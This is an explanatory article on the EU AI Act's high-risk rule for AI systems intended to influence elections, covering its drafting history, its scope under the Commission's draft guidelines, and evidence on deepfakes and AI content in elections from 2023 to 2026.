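# AI systems intended to influence elections: the EU AI Act's high-risk rule and the evidence behind it

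## What does the rule say, and why was it written?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. Much of the Act depends on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification, exam grading and asylum claims. The last entry, point 8(b), concerns elections. According to *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the official text, it covers any AI system intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or for influencing how people vote in one. A system on the list counts as high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. High-risk systems are legal, but the people who build and use them must meet certain conditions.

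The second sentence of point 8(b), the logistics exemption, excludes systems "to the output of which natural persons are not directly exposed". Natural persons are human beings, as distinct from companies. The legislators' example is a tool for running a campaign's administration or logistics. The rule therefore covers a chatbot built to argue a party's case to voters, but not a program that tracks the party's hall bookings and leaflet stocks.

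### Tiers and roles

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself, and it sorts them into tiers. The top tier is a short list of prohibited practices. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers that legislates jointly with it) added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with transparency duties. For instance, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial. For everything else, the Act requires little more than that firms support their staff's understanding of AI. A system can belong to two tiers at once. A campaign chatbot would be high-risk, and its provider would also have to ensure that voters know they are talking to a machine.

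A person's or organisation's obligations under the Act depend on whether they are a provider, a deployer or both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act with the 2026 changes, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. If a software firm sells a canvassing chatbot to a political party, the firm is the provider and the party is the deployer. A party that commissions its own chatbot and runs it under the party's name is both. A supporter who uses an AI tool at home to write posts for a favourite candidate is neither. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone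 uses the system's output in the EU, so on paper it covers an influence operation run from abroad.

Whether point 8(b) covers a system depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider means it for, as stated in the instructions, advertising and sales statements, and technical documentation. A system that sways many votes is not covered if its provider built and sold it for something else. Under Article 25, someone who repurposes an ordinary system for a use on the high-risk list can become responsible for the provider's duties.

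### What high-risk status requires

Most of the work falls on the provider, who must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria;
- write technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance;
- build the system so that it logs events automatically and people can oversee it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
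- register the system in an EU database.

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its logs. The 2026 amendments let small and mid-sized companies, probably including many campaign software vendors, use a simplified form for the documentation.

These are product-safety requirements, and they fit elections a little awkwardly. The European Union's amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists the risks behind them in its recitals (the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's articles): bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These are mostly ways for a system to go wrong. But the Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. For a system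 under point 8(b), that purpose is to influence votes, so a system that performs well is one that influences them well. The documentation and logs may be more useful here, because they would help an authority reconstruct what a campaign's chatbot told people.

No outside body checks any of this before the system goes on sale. Under Article 43, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include election systems, assess their own conformity (European Commission, *Article 43*). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies its own quality-management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design and development process matches that documentation. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Only biometric systems, in point 1, may need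 a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. The Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to election systems by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

A political party that uses such a system will probably not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights either. The duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, requires a deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the use may affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee the system and what happens if the harm occurs. It applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, but Article 27 does not name parties. The European Commission's *Recital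 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services in private hands, and campaigning does not closely resemble any of them. A ministry that used a chatbot to promote one side of a referendum would have to do the assessment, but a party that did the same would not, unless national law made it a public-law body.

Enforcement therefore comes mostly after the fact. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has had sole charge of systems whose provider also developed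 the underlying general-purpose AI model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Union left some listed uses with national authorities, including AI for the administration of justice, the other half of point 8, but made no such exception for elections. The AI Office would therefore supervise an election persuasion product that a big AI developer built on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise the same product if a campaign agency built it on someone else's model.

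Voters can also complain to the authority. They have a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on an Annex III system, but this is of limited use here, because a chatbot that persuades someone to vote differently does not make a decision about them the way a credit-scoring system does.

### From courts to campaigns

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rule on election influence. Point 8 was already headed "Administration of justice and democratic processes", but it covered only tools to help judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts.

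The election entry came from Parliament. *Draft Report* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), written by the two members in charge of the bill and dated 20 April 2022, proposed several additions to Annex III. Amendment 295 covered AI systems used by or on behalf of political parties, candidates or public authorities to influence people's votes in local, national or European Parliament elections. Amendment 296 covered systems that process or count ballots. Amendment 297 went well beyond elections. Under a new heading, "other applications", it covered software that writes complex text, such as news articles, novels and scientific papers, that a reader would wrongly take for human work. It also covered software that makes deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered recordings that resemble real people and would falsely appear authentic.

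The three amendments carry no justifications of their own, but the explanatory statement at the end of the draft gives reasons. Benifei and Tudorache argued that systems that influence or count votes can affect a large number of citizens and so have the potential "to impact the very functioning of our democracy". They wanted systems that produce AI-written text and deepfakes to meet the high-risk requirements as well as the transparency duties, because of their potential to deceive. They also stressed that, for high-risk systems in general, the label does not make a system undesirable, and that compliance should make it more trustworthy and more likely to succeed on the European market. The statement cites no incident and no study of AI changing votes. The draft included only points on which the two members could easily agree, which suggests that they did not disagree about adding election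 influence.

The Council settled its own position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, and Parliament's full chamber voted on 14 June 2023. The amendments of the European Parliament (2024), which the EU's Official Journal printed in January 2024, no longer limit the election entry to parties, candidates and public authorities. Amendment 739 applies no matter who uses the system, so a lobby group, a company or a covert network falls under the rule as much as a party does. For the first time, the entry also covers referendums and the "outcome" of an election, which it treats as separate from people's voting behaviour.

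Amendment 739 also introduced the logistics exemption. No reason is printed beside it, but the new wording suggests one. Nearly everything a campaign does, including managing its mailing list, is meant to influence the outcome of an election. Once Parliament had added "outcome" to the first sentence, the rule needed a limit to avoid covering all the software a party's office uses. Amendment 295 had less need of a limit because it referred only to influencing people in the exercise of their vote.

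Ballot counting, AI-written text and deepfakes had all been removed from the high-risk list by June 2023. The final Act instead applies marking and labelling duties to generated and manipulated content, under its transparency tier. Ballot-counting systems have no entry of their own on the high-risk list, and they do not obviously fit point 8(b), because they are meant to record votes, not influence them.

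In Amendment 740, Parliament added a new entry for the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees. "Very large" is a category from the EU's Digital Services Act, for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Unlike the entry on elections, this one would have applied whether or not the system was intended to influence a vote, and even when no election was taking place. Any AI system that such a platform used to recommend its users' posts to other users would have been high-risk.

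The negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament formally approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July. In the deal, the negotiators dropped the recommender entry and kept the election entry almost word for word. One small change was to replace "and" with "or" in the example of exempt tools. Parliament's version described tools that "organise, optimise and structure" campaigns from an administrative "and" logistic point of view. Both lists now end in "or", so a tool that does only one of these things fits the example. Parliament had extended the neighbouring entry, on courts, to administrative bodies, but the final text covers only judicial authorities.

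It is harder to establish why the negotiators kept the exemption and dropped the recommender entry. The classification of high-risk systems was still open that autumn. A note from the Presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) sought a revised mandate on the subject before talks on 2 and 3 October, with a compromise that took elements from more than one institution's approach. The final Act gives no argument for the exemption. The recommender entry was most likely dropped because it overlapped with the Digital Services Act, which already makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. In 2026 the European Union stated in recitals that the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits are the first point of entry for AI systems embedded in such platforms. That fits the overlap explanation, but the text came later and does not prove what the negotiators had in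 mind in 2023.

### The official reasons

Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital for point 8(b), on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, gives two reasons for the rule. The first is the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote", a right it attributes to Article 39 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The second is the risk of harm to democracy and the rule of law. The recital also leaves a separate EU regulation on political advertising unchanged.

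Both reasons are weaker than they first appear. Article 39 of the Charter concerns European Parliament elections, while point 8(b) covers every election and referendum, so the case for covering national and regional votes rests mostly on the second, vaguer reason. The recital describes "undue" and "external" interference, but the rule omits both words and covers influence, which every campaign seeks. Point 8(b) therefore doesn't distinguish a foreign bot network from a domestic party that openly uses a chatbot to canvass for votes. It is also unclear whether "external" means from abroad or from outside the voter's own judgement.

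Under Recital 52 of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, a stand-alone system belongs on the high-risk list if its intended purpose creates a high risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, taking into account how severe and how probable the harm could be. Benifei and Tudorache argued that the harm could be severe because it could affect many citizens and the working of democracy itself. Their explanatory statement addressed probability only with the word "potential", and Recital 62 adds nothing about it. In 2022 there was little experience from which to judge how probable the harm was.

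### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for all Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026, after nine hours of negotiation according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Union explained the delay by saying that the technical standards providers would follow were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Its explanation did not involve elections, and the wording of point 8(b) did not change.

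The transparency duties followed the earlier timetable. Providers of new systems that generate synthetic content have had to mark that content since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

The new date also determines which election systems the duties apply to. A system lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was sold before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. No such deadline applies to systems intended for parties and campaign agencies, so a persuasion tool that a vendor launches before the 2027 date and leaves essentially unchanged could still be lawfully used, without meeting the high-risk duties, in the European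 Parliament elections due in 2029.

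## Which systems does the rule cover, and which does it leave out?

Point 8(b) leaves many questions open. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest attempt to settle them, with thirteen paragraphs on elections and a list of examples. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a commentary by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy. No final version had appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But enforcement authorities will probably start from the guidelines, and so will providers, who have to classify their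 own systems.

### The two conditions

According to the draft, point 8(b) covers a system only if its provider intends it to influence an election or referendum and people are directly exposed to its output.

The Commission says a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". But it reads "influence" broadly, to include whether people vote as well as how they vote, so the rule would cover a chatbot designed to persuade a rival's supporters to stay at home or spoil their ballots. The rule applies to local and regional votes as well as national and European ones. A tool that its provider advertised for influencing voters is high-risk even if it changes no votes. This makes practical sense, since the provider has to classify the system before releasing it, when nobody can yet measure its effect on voters.

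The rule also applies regardless of who uses the system. The Commission expects most deployers to be parties, political foundations, candidates and campaign organisations, but it also includes advocacy groups. Media outlets mostly fall outside the rule, unless they are run by a party, are affiliated with a campaign, or offer a voter advice application (a tool that matches a person's views with party positions).

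### One campaign's tools

A hypothetical party uses seven AI tools in a regional election. Three of them deal with voters directly, and the Commission would count all three as high-risk.

The party's ad-targeting system chooses which voters see which political ads. It meets both conditions because its purpose is to win votes and its choices appear on voters' screens. The party's chatbot meets them even more clearly because it is a virtual spokesperson, designed to discuss politics with voters and win their support for the candidate.

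Voter advice applications, which ask people about their political views and show them the closest party, are a less obvious case. Many providers would say that they mean to inform voters, not influence them. The Commission includes these applications because personalised recommendations can steer people towards a party. That argument is about what the tool can do, which fits poorly with the Commission's own position that capability is not enough. A questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system under the Act if it has no adaptive or inferential features, so two applications could give the same voter the same answer and only one of them would be high-risk.

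Voters don't interact directly with the other four tools. One schedules rallies and assigns party members to them, which is the kind of work the logistics exemption describes. The Commission also places tools that select "topics to focus on" under this exemption, although choosing topics is a large part of political strategy. Another tool analyses the party's donor records to predict who will give again, which the same exemption covers. A third drafts slogans and other campaign text for staff to review and deliver, and the Commission excludes it from the rule too. The last tool checks the tone of text that staff have written, flags unclear or counterproductive wording and suggests changes. The Commission treats it as within point 8(b) but says that its provider could use the Article 6(3) filter to exempt it.

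### How the Article 6(3) filter works

The filter is for systems that are on the high-risk list but have little influence on the decision that matters. A provider can use it if the system does any one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
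- prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that it is harmless. But the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly. The tone checker qualifies because it only refines text that a person has already written. It would no longer qualify if it replaced that text with something substantially different.

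The provider must record its assessment before releasing the system, including why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why it does no profiling. It must also register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified registration, but the European Union kept the requirement because it considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can ask for the provider's assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

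A listed system that profiles people cannot use the filter and is always high-risk under Article 6(3). Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or sex does not necessarily count. Suppose the vendor upgrades the tone checker so that it rewords each leaflet to suit the recipient's predicted political leaning. The tool still improves human text, but it is now high-risk because it profiles people. The likely reason for the rule is that the filter is meant for tools that make no important judgement about anyone, and a profile is such a judgement. Ad-targeting systems usually profile people, so the filter will rarely help their providers.

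The donor predictor also profiles people, since it estimates what individuals will do, but the rule still doesn't cover it. Profiling only prevents a provider from using the filter, and this provider doesn't need the filter because the logistics exemption already takes the tool out of point 8(b).

### Systems with many uses

A social media platform's ordinary recommender system does not meet the purpose condition. The Commission accepts that such a system can affect political opinions, because it recommends political posts along with everything else, but the provider did not build it for that purpose. The rule does cover a specialised recommender system that delivers political ads.

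General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The Commission leaves them out if they have sufficient safeguards. Its examples are a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral information, such as how to register, when to vote and where to find the parties' official websites.

A chatbot without such safeguards may well be high-risk. Under the draft's chapter on general principles, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing or examples contradicted that exclusion.

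The Commission's reading is a big step, and a chatbot company could challenge it. The Act distinguishes foreseeable misuse from intended purpose, and failing to forbid a use is not obviously the same as intending it. The company could also point to the 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images. According to the recitals, that ban covers both systems intended to make such images and systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Point 8(b) uses only the word "intended", so a court might conclude that the legislators would have added a foreseeability test for elections if they had wanted one. If the Commission's reading stands, the cheapest response for most chatbot companies would be to make their products refuse to give voting advice.

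The Commission's election examples do not include a voice-cloning tool, but its principles partly indicate whether the rule would cover one. A company that sells a voice cloner for any use, without exclusions, risks meeting the purpose condition. Whether voters are directly exposed to the output then depends on how the cloner is used. If a campaign worker makes a recording in a candidate's cloned voice and posts it, the cloner resembles the slogan generator, because a person delivers the output. If the cloner talks to voters live on the phone, they are directly exposed to its output. A firm that turned an ordinary cloner into an election calling service could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if the original developer never considered elections.

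### Problems with the Commission's reasoning

The slogan generator is the hardest exclusion to defend, because voters see the slogans. The Commission argues that the generator only helps to prepare campaign material and so is not intended to influence the outcome, but a campaign slogan has hardly any other purpose. A better argument is that "directly exposed" means that voters see a system's output without a person reviewing it first. On that reading, a staff member who approves a slogan takes responsibility for it, much as a newspaper editor does, and the slogan reaches voters as the party's message.

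That line is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the staff member. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use, because it cannot change the system's purpose. The draft also sets no standard for reviewing slogans, though someone who approves 2,000 personalised messages an hour is not usefully reviewing them. For one of the filter's conditions, by contrast, it requires human review to be "meaningful and comprehensive".

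A provider might split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If those parts work together, the Commission would assess them as a single system, so a slogan generator that fed its text straight into the ad-targeting system would probably be high-risk too. The exclusion also applies only to generators that do not distribute the text themselves.

The exclusion looks even stranger because the Commission puts the tone checker, which only edits text, under point 8(b) but leaves out the generator, which writes it. The checker's vendor has to document and register its product to escape the high-risk duties, while the generator's vendor has to do neither. Voters are no more directly exposed to the checker's suggestions than to the generator's drafts, so the final guidelines could sensibly leave both out.

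The Commission says that influencing an outcome can go beyond influencing voters, and gives redrawing constituencies as an example. Map-drawing software would meet the purpose condition, but only the officials who use it see its output, so it would fail the exposure condition and point 8(b) would not cover it. The same is true of most ways to influence an outcome without addressing voters, so the word "outcome" adds very little to the rule's scope.

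The Commission's treatment of foreign interference is also hard to reconcile with the rule's official justification. The Commission cites Recital 62's concern about external interference to argue for a broad reading of voting behaviour. Later in the draft, it leaves manipulation and foreign interference to other EU laws and describes the AI Act as a product-safety law for systems that people use legitimately. A foreign operation's persuasion bots would still formally be high-risk, but people who hide their identity will not register them in an EU database, so the rule will mostly affect lawful campaigns and their suppliers.

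### What other EU laws do

The AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise would not have. Another covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is likely to.

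That requirement makes the bans difficult to use in elections. In *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act?* (2024), EPD asked whether a changed vote, or even a changed election result, would legally count as harm, and how anyone would measure it or trace it to a particular system. The Commission's guidelines on the bans lack concrete election examples, as EPD complained in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act*, and EPD (2025) found little guidance in them on proving significant harm or a causal link. Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's political opinions. That ban has no harm requirement, but few campaigns are likely to need such a system.

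The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They include a requirement that deployers disclose deepfakes. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, two weeks before the duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Article 50 applies to some tools that point 8(b) leaves out, including the slogan generator and a neutral chatbot that an election authority uses to tell people where to vote.

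The Political Advertising Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/900) regulates the ads themselves. Political ads must carry a label and show who paid for them. Online, advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, is banned. In the three months before a vote, firms generally cannot sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. This restriction addresses foreign interference much more directly than point 8(b) does, but it applies only to paid advertising.

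The main law for ordinary recommender systems is the Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms to cover harm to electoral processes in their risk assessments, but smaller platforms do not have this duty.

### Is the rule too narrow?

In 2024, EPD objected mainly to the word "intended". The technology that delivers political ads can deliver any other kind of ad, so its provider can plausibly say that it did not intend the technology for elections. EPD also saw the logistics exemption as a loophole, and concluded that even the microtargeting of political ads hardly fitted the rule. It asked the Commission to give examples and to interpret intention more broadly, based on due diligence.

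Under the draft guidelines, the rule covers ad targeting and applies whoever deploys the system, without requiring proof that the system changed any votes. EPD welcomed the guidelines in September 2026 and described their scope as much broader than expected. But it asked the Commission to clarify when the rule covers general-purpose chatbots and which safeguards would exempt them. It also asked for a separate category for recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress election content. Finally, it wanted the Commission to exclude tools that detect cyberattacks on election systems or check voter eligibility lists.

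EPD's strongest remaining objection concerns voter analytics, the kind of work that made the consultancy Cambridge Analytica notorious. The Commission excludes tools that research agencies use solely to inform the public or other interested parties. EPD argues that the same analysis often feeds into microtargeting or campaign strategy, and that the rule should cover it when its output feeds directly into efforts to influence voters. The Commission's approach to combined systems may already do this where analytics software is connected to an ad-targeting system. The gap arises when a person passes on the results instead. For example, a program might score every household by how persuadable it is, and canvassers might use the scores to decide which doors to knock on. Because voters meet the canvasser and never see the score, the tool appears to fall outside point 8(b), even though it has profiled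 the whole constituency.

There is still a good case for keeping the rule narrow. Campaigning is largely an attempt to change votes, and the Commission acknowledges that this is legitimate if it is lawful. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, holds that opinions and information of all kinds should in principle circulate freely before an election. If point 8(b) covered every program that helped produce a leaflet, software firms might stop selling to small parties rather than take on the high-risk duties, while large parties could pay for compliance.

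Direct exposure is a sensible limit for campaign text. When staff approve a leaflet, rivals and journalists can read it and hold the party responsible, even if AI wrote the first draft. A chatbot, by contrast, can hold thousands of private conversations with voters, and party staff may never read most of what it tells them. The argument for the limit is weaker for voter scoring, because rivals and journalists cannot inspect the scores and the voters concerned may not know they have been scored.

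## What did deepfakes and other AI content do in elections from 2024 on?

Since 2023, parties, political consultants, anonymous account holders and foreign operatives have used AI to make election content. Nobody has shown that any of it changed a result, although in several cases nobody had the data to find out. Much of the early alarm came from two fake voice recordings, one in Slovakia and one in the US state of New Hampshire.

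### Two fake recordings

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread on social media in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which made the clip harder to rebut. Meta's rules on AI-manipulated media covered video but not audio at the time. Nobody has publicly established who made the clip.

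Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with 18% of the vote, against 23% for Robert Fico's Smer. Some commentators abroad blamed the clip, partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit polls question people who have already voted, so a late fake cannot explain why they were wrong. If the two parties had otherwise been level, the clip would have had to move about one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's voters to Smer in two days. A smaller effect is possible, but nobody measured one. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, found the claim that the clip decided the election unsupported. They pointed instead to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to the politicians who were already spreading disinformation. Point 8(b) would probably not have covered the voice-cloning system, because a person posted the finished recording.

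Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged Democrats to stay home and save their vote for November. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The state's attorney general put the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, which the magician said took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar.

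Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). It later fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, after the defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

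Biden won easily even as a write-in candidate, and nobody has shown how many people the call kept at home. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a hired impersonator could have imitated Biden's voice about as easily. They also argue that the trick depended on people believing the president had phoned them personally. The second argument is weaker, since American voters are used to recorded messages from politicians. Point 8(b) would probably not have covered this voice cloner either, because it did not talk to voters live.

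### The counts made after 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI-made political content in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they also estimated what the same content would have cost without AI.

Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Candidates and their supporters accounted for 22 of the 78, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve their campaign material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, 35 were political and four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Making any of the deceptive items without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

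The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also compares deepfakes with "cheap fakes", misleading media made with ordinary editing, actors or false captions. In the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. One Indian cheap fake cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

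The sample includes only fakes that journalists noticed. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, started in September 2023, has 133 entries. The two authors also had to infer intent from the outside. They estimated the cost of each fake separately, which overlooks AI's main strength, producing content in bulk. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for one video, but a thousand videos at that price would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

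Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only confirmed AI fakes that had gone viral. They found 16 in the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They saw no sign of a meaningful effect on the results, but they did find other harm, including abuse of the politicians shown and confusion about whether genuine material was real.

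Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its partner fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, including those in the US, India, the UK and the EU. Meta had far more data than any outside researcher, but it also had an interest in reporting a low number. The percentage is also hard to interpret because the total included misinformation on every subject, but only items that fact-checkers had time to rate.

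All three counts suggest that the surge of fakes many people predicted for 2024 did not happen. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of fakes, because a joke that fifty people saw counts the same as a forged confession released on the eve of a close vote. They also miss most of what circulates in private messaging groups, and AI-written text that nobody recognises as AI-written.

Virality is also a poor measure of whether a fake changed votes. View counts include repeat viewings, bots, foreigners and people who watched only to laugh. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so a fake can be very popular among voters who had already decided. To show that it changed votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, and usually only the platform has data on who saw it.

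### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the only country where a court has cancelled a national election partly because of online activity, and people often cite it as proof of what AI can do. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who polled in single digits until shortly before the vote, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

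The evidence for a coordinated campaign on TikTok is fairly good. Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. They also described influencers who took money to promote Georgescu without labelling the posts as political advertising. TikTok's recommender system then showed the videos to a mass audience. On 17 December the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether TikTok had done enough to address the risk of people manipulating that system.

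It is less clear who was behind the campaign. The documents pointed towards a state actor and described Russian methods, but gave the public little direct proof. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. It is also unknown how many votes these efforts changed. Georgescu's videos may have spread partly because many Romanians liked them, since recommender systems amplify both real and paid-for enthusiasm. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

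There is even less evidence on generative AI. The court mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" in the campaign, but it objected mainly that one candidate had received preferential exposure through the abuse of platform algorithms, in breach of electoral law. No deepfake played a central part in the case. The operation as described relied on fake or dormant accounts, undisclosed payments and a ranking system. People could have run the accounts and made the videos without generative AI.

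TikTok's recommender system may well be AI in the legal sense, so it is fair to say that AI was involved. But point 8(b) does not cover ordinary recommender systems like TikTok's. Parliament's Amendment 740, which was abandoned, would have made it high-risk. Point 8(b) would have covered AI software designed to pose as voters and post for Georgescu, but no public evidence shows that the operators used any.

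### European elections in 2025

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a video on Facebook imitated a bulletin by the public broadcaster RTÉ. It showed an AI-generated version of Catherine Connolly, the favourite, announcing her withdrawal from the race. Meta removed the video after complaints, and Connolly won with 63% of the vote. The fake clearly did not decide the election, although it could have kept some of her supporters at home.

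In the Netherlands, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed that two members of parliament for Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom ran an anonymous Facebook page that posted AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing list. Wilders apologised. Both Timmermans's list and Wilders's party then lost seats, but nothing links either loss to the images. Point 8(b) would probably not have covered the tools used in either case.

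### The US midterms of 2026

Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes a deepfake ad against Zohran Mamdani, who later won New York's mayoral race. Andrew Cuomo's side posted the ad briefly, then deleted it. In Utah, someone posted an AI-generated image of false election results before the polls closed, and the lieutenant governor had to warn voters about it.

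A year later this had become a normal way to make attack ads. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads and about $20 million in spending on them in its May count, rising to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group had found 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending by 11 October. The group had detected less than $50,000 in spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated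 groups.

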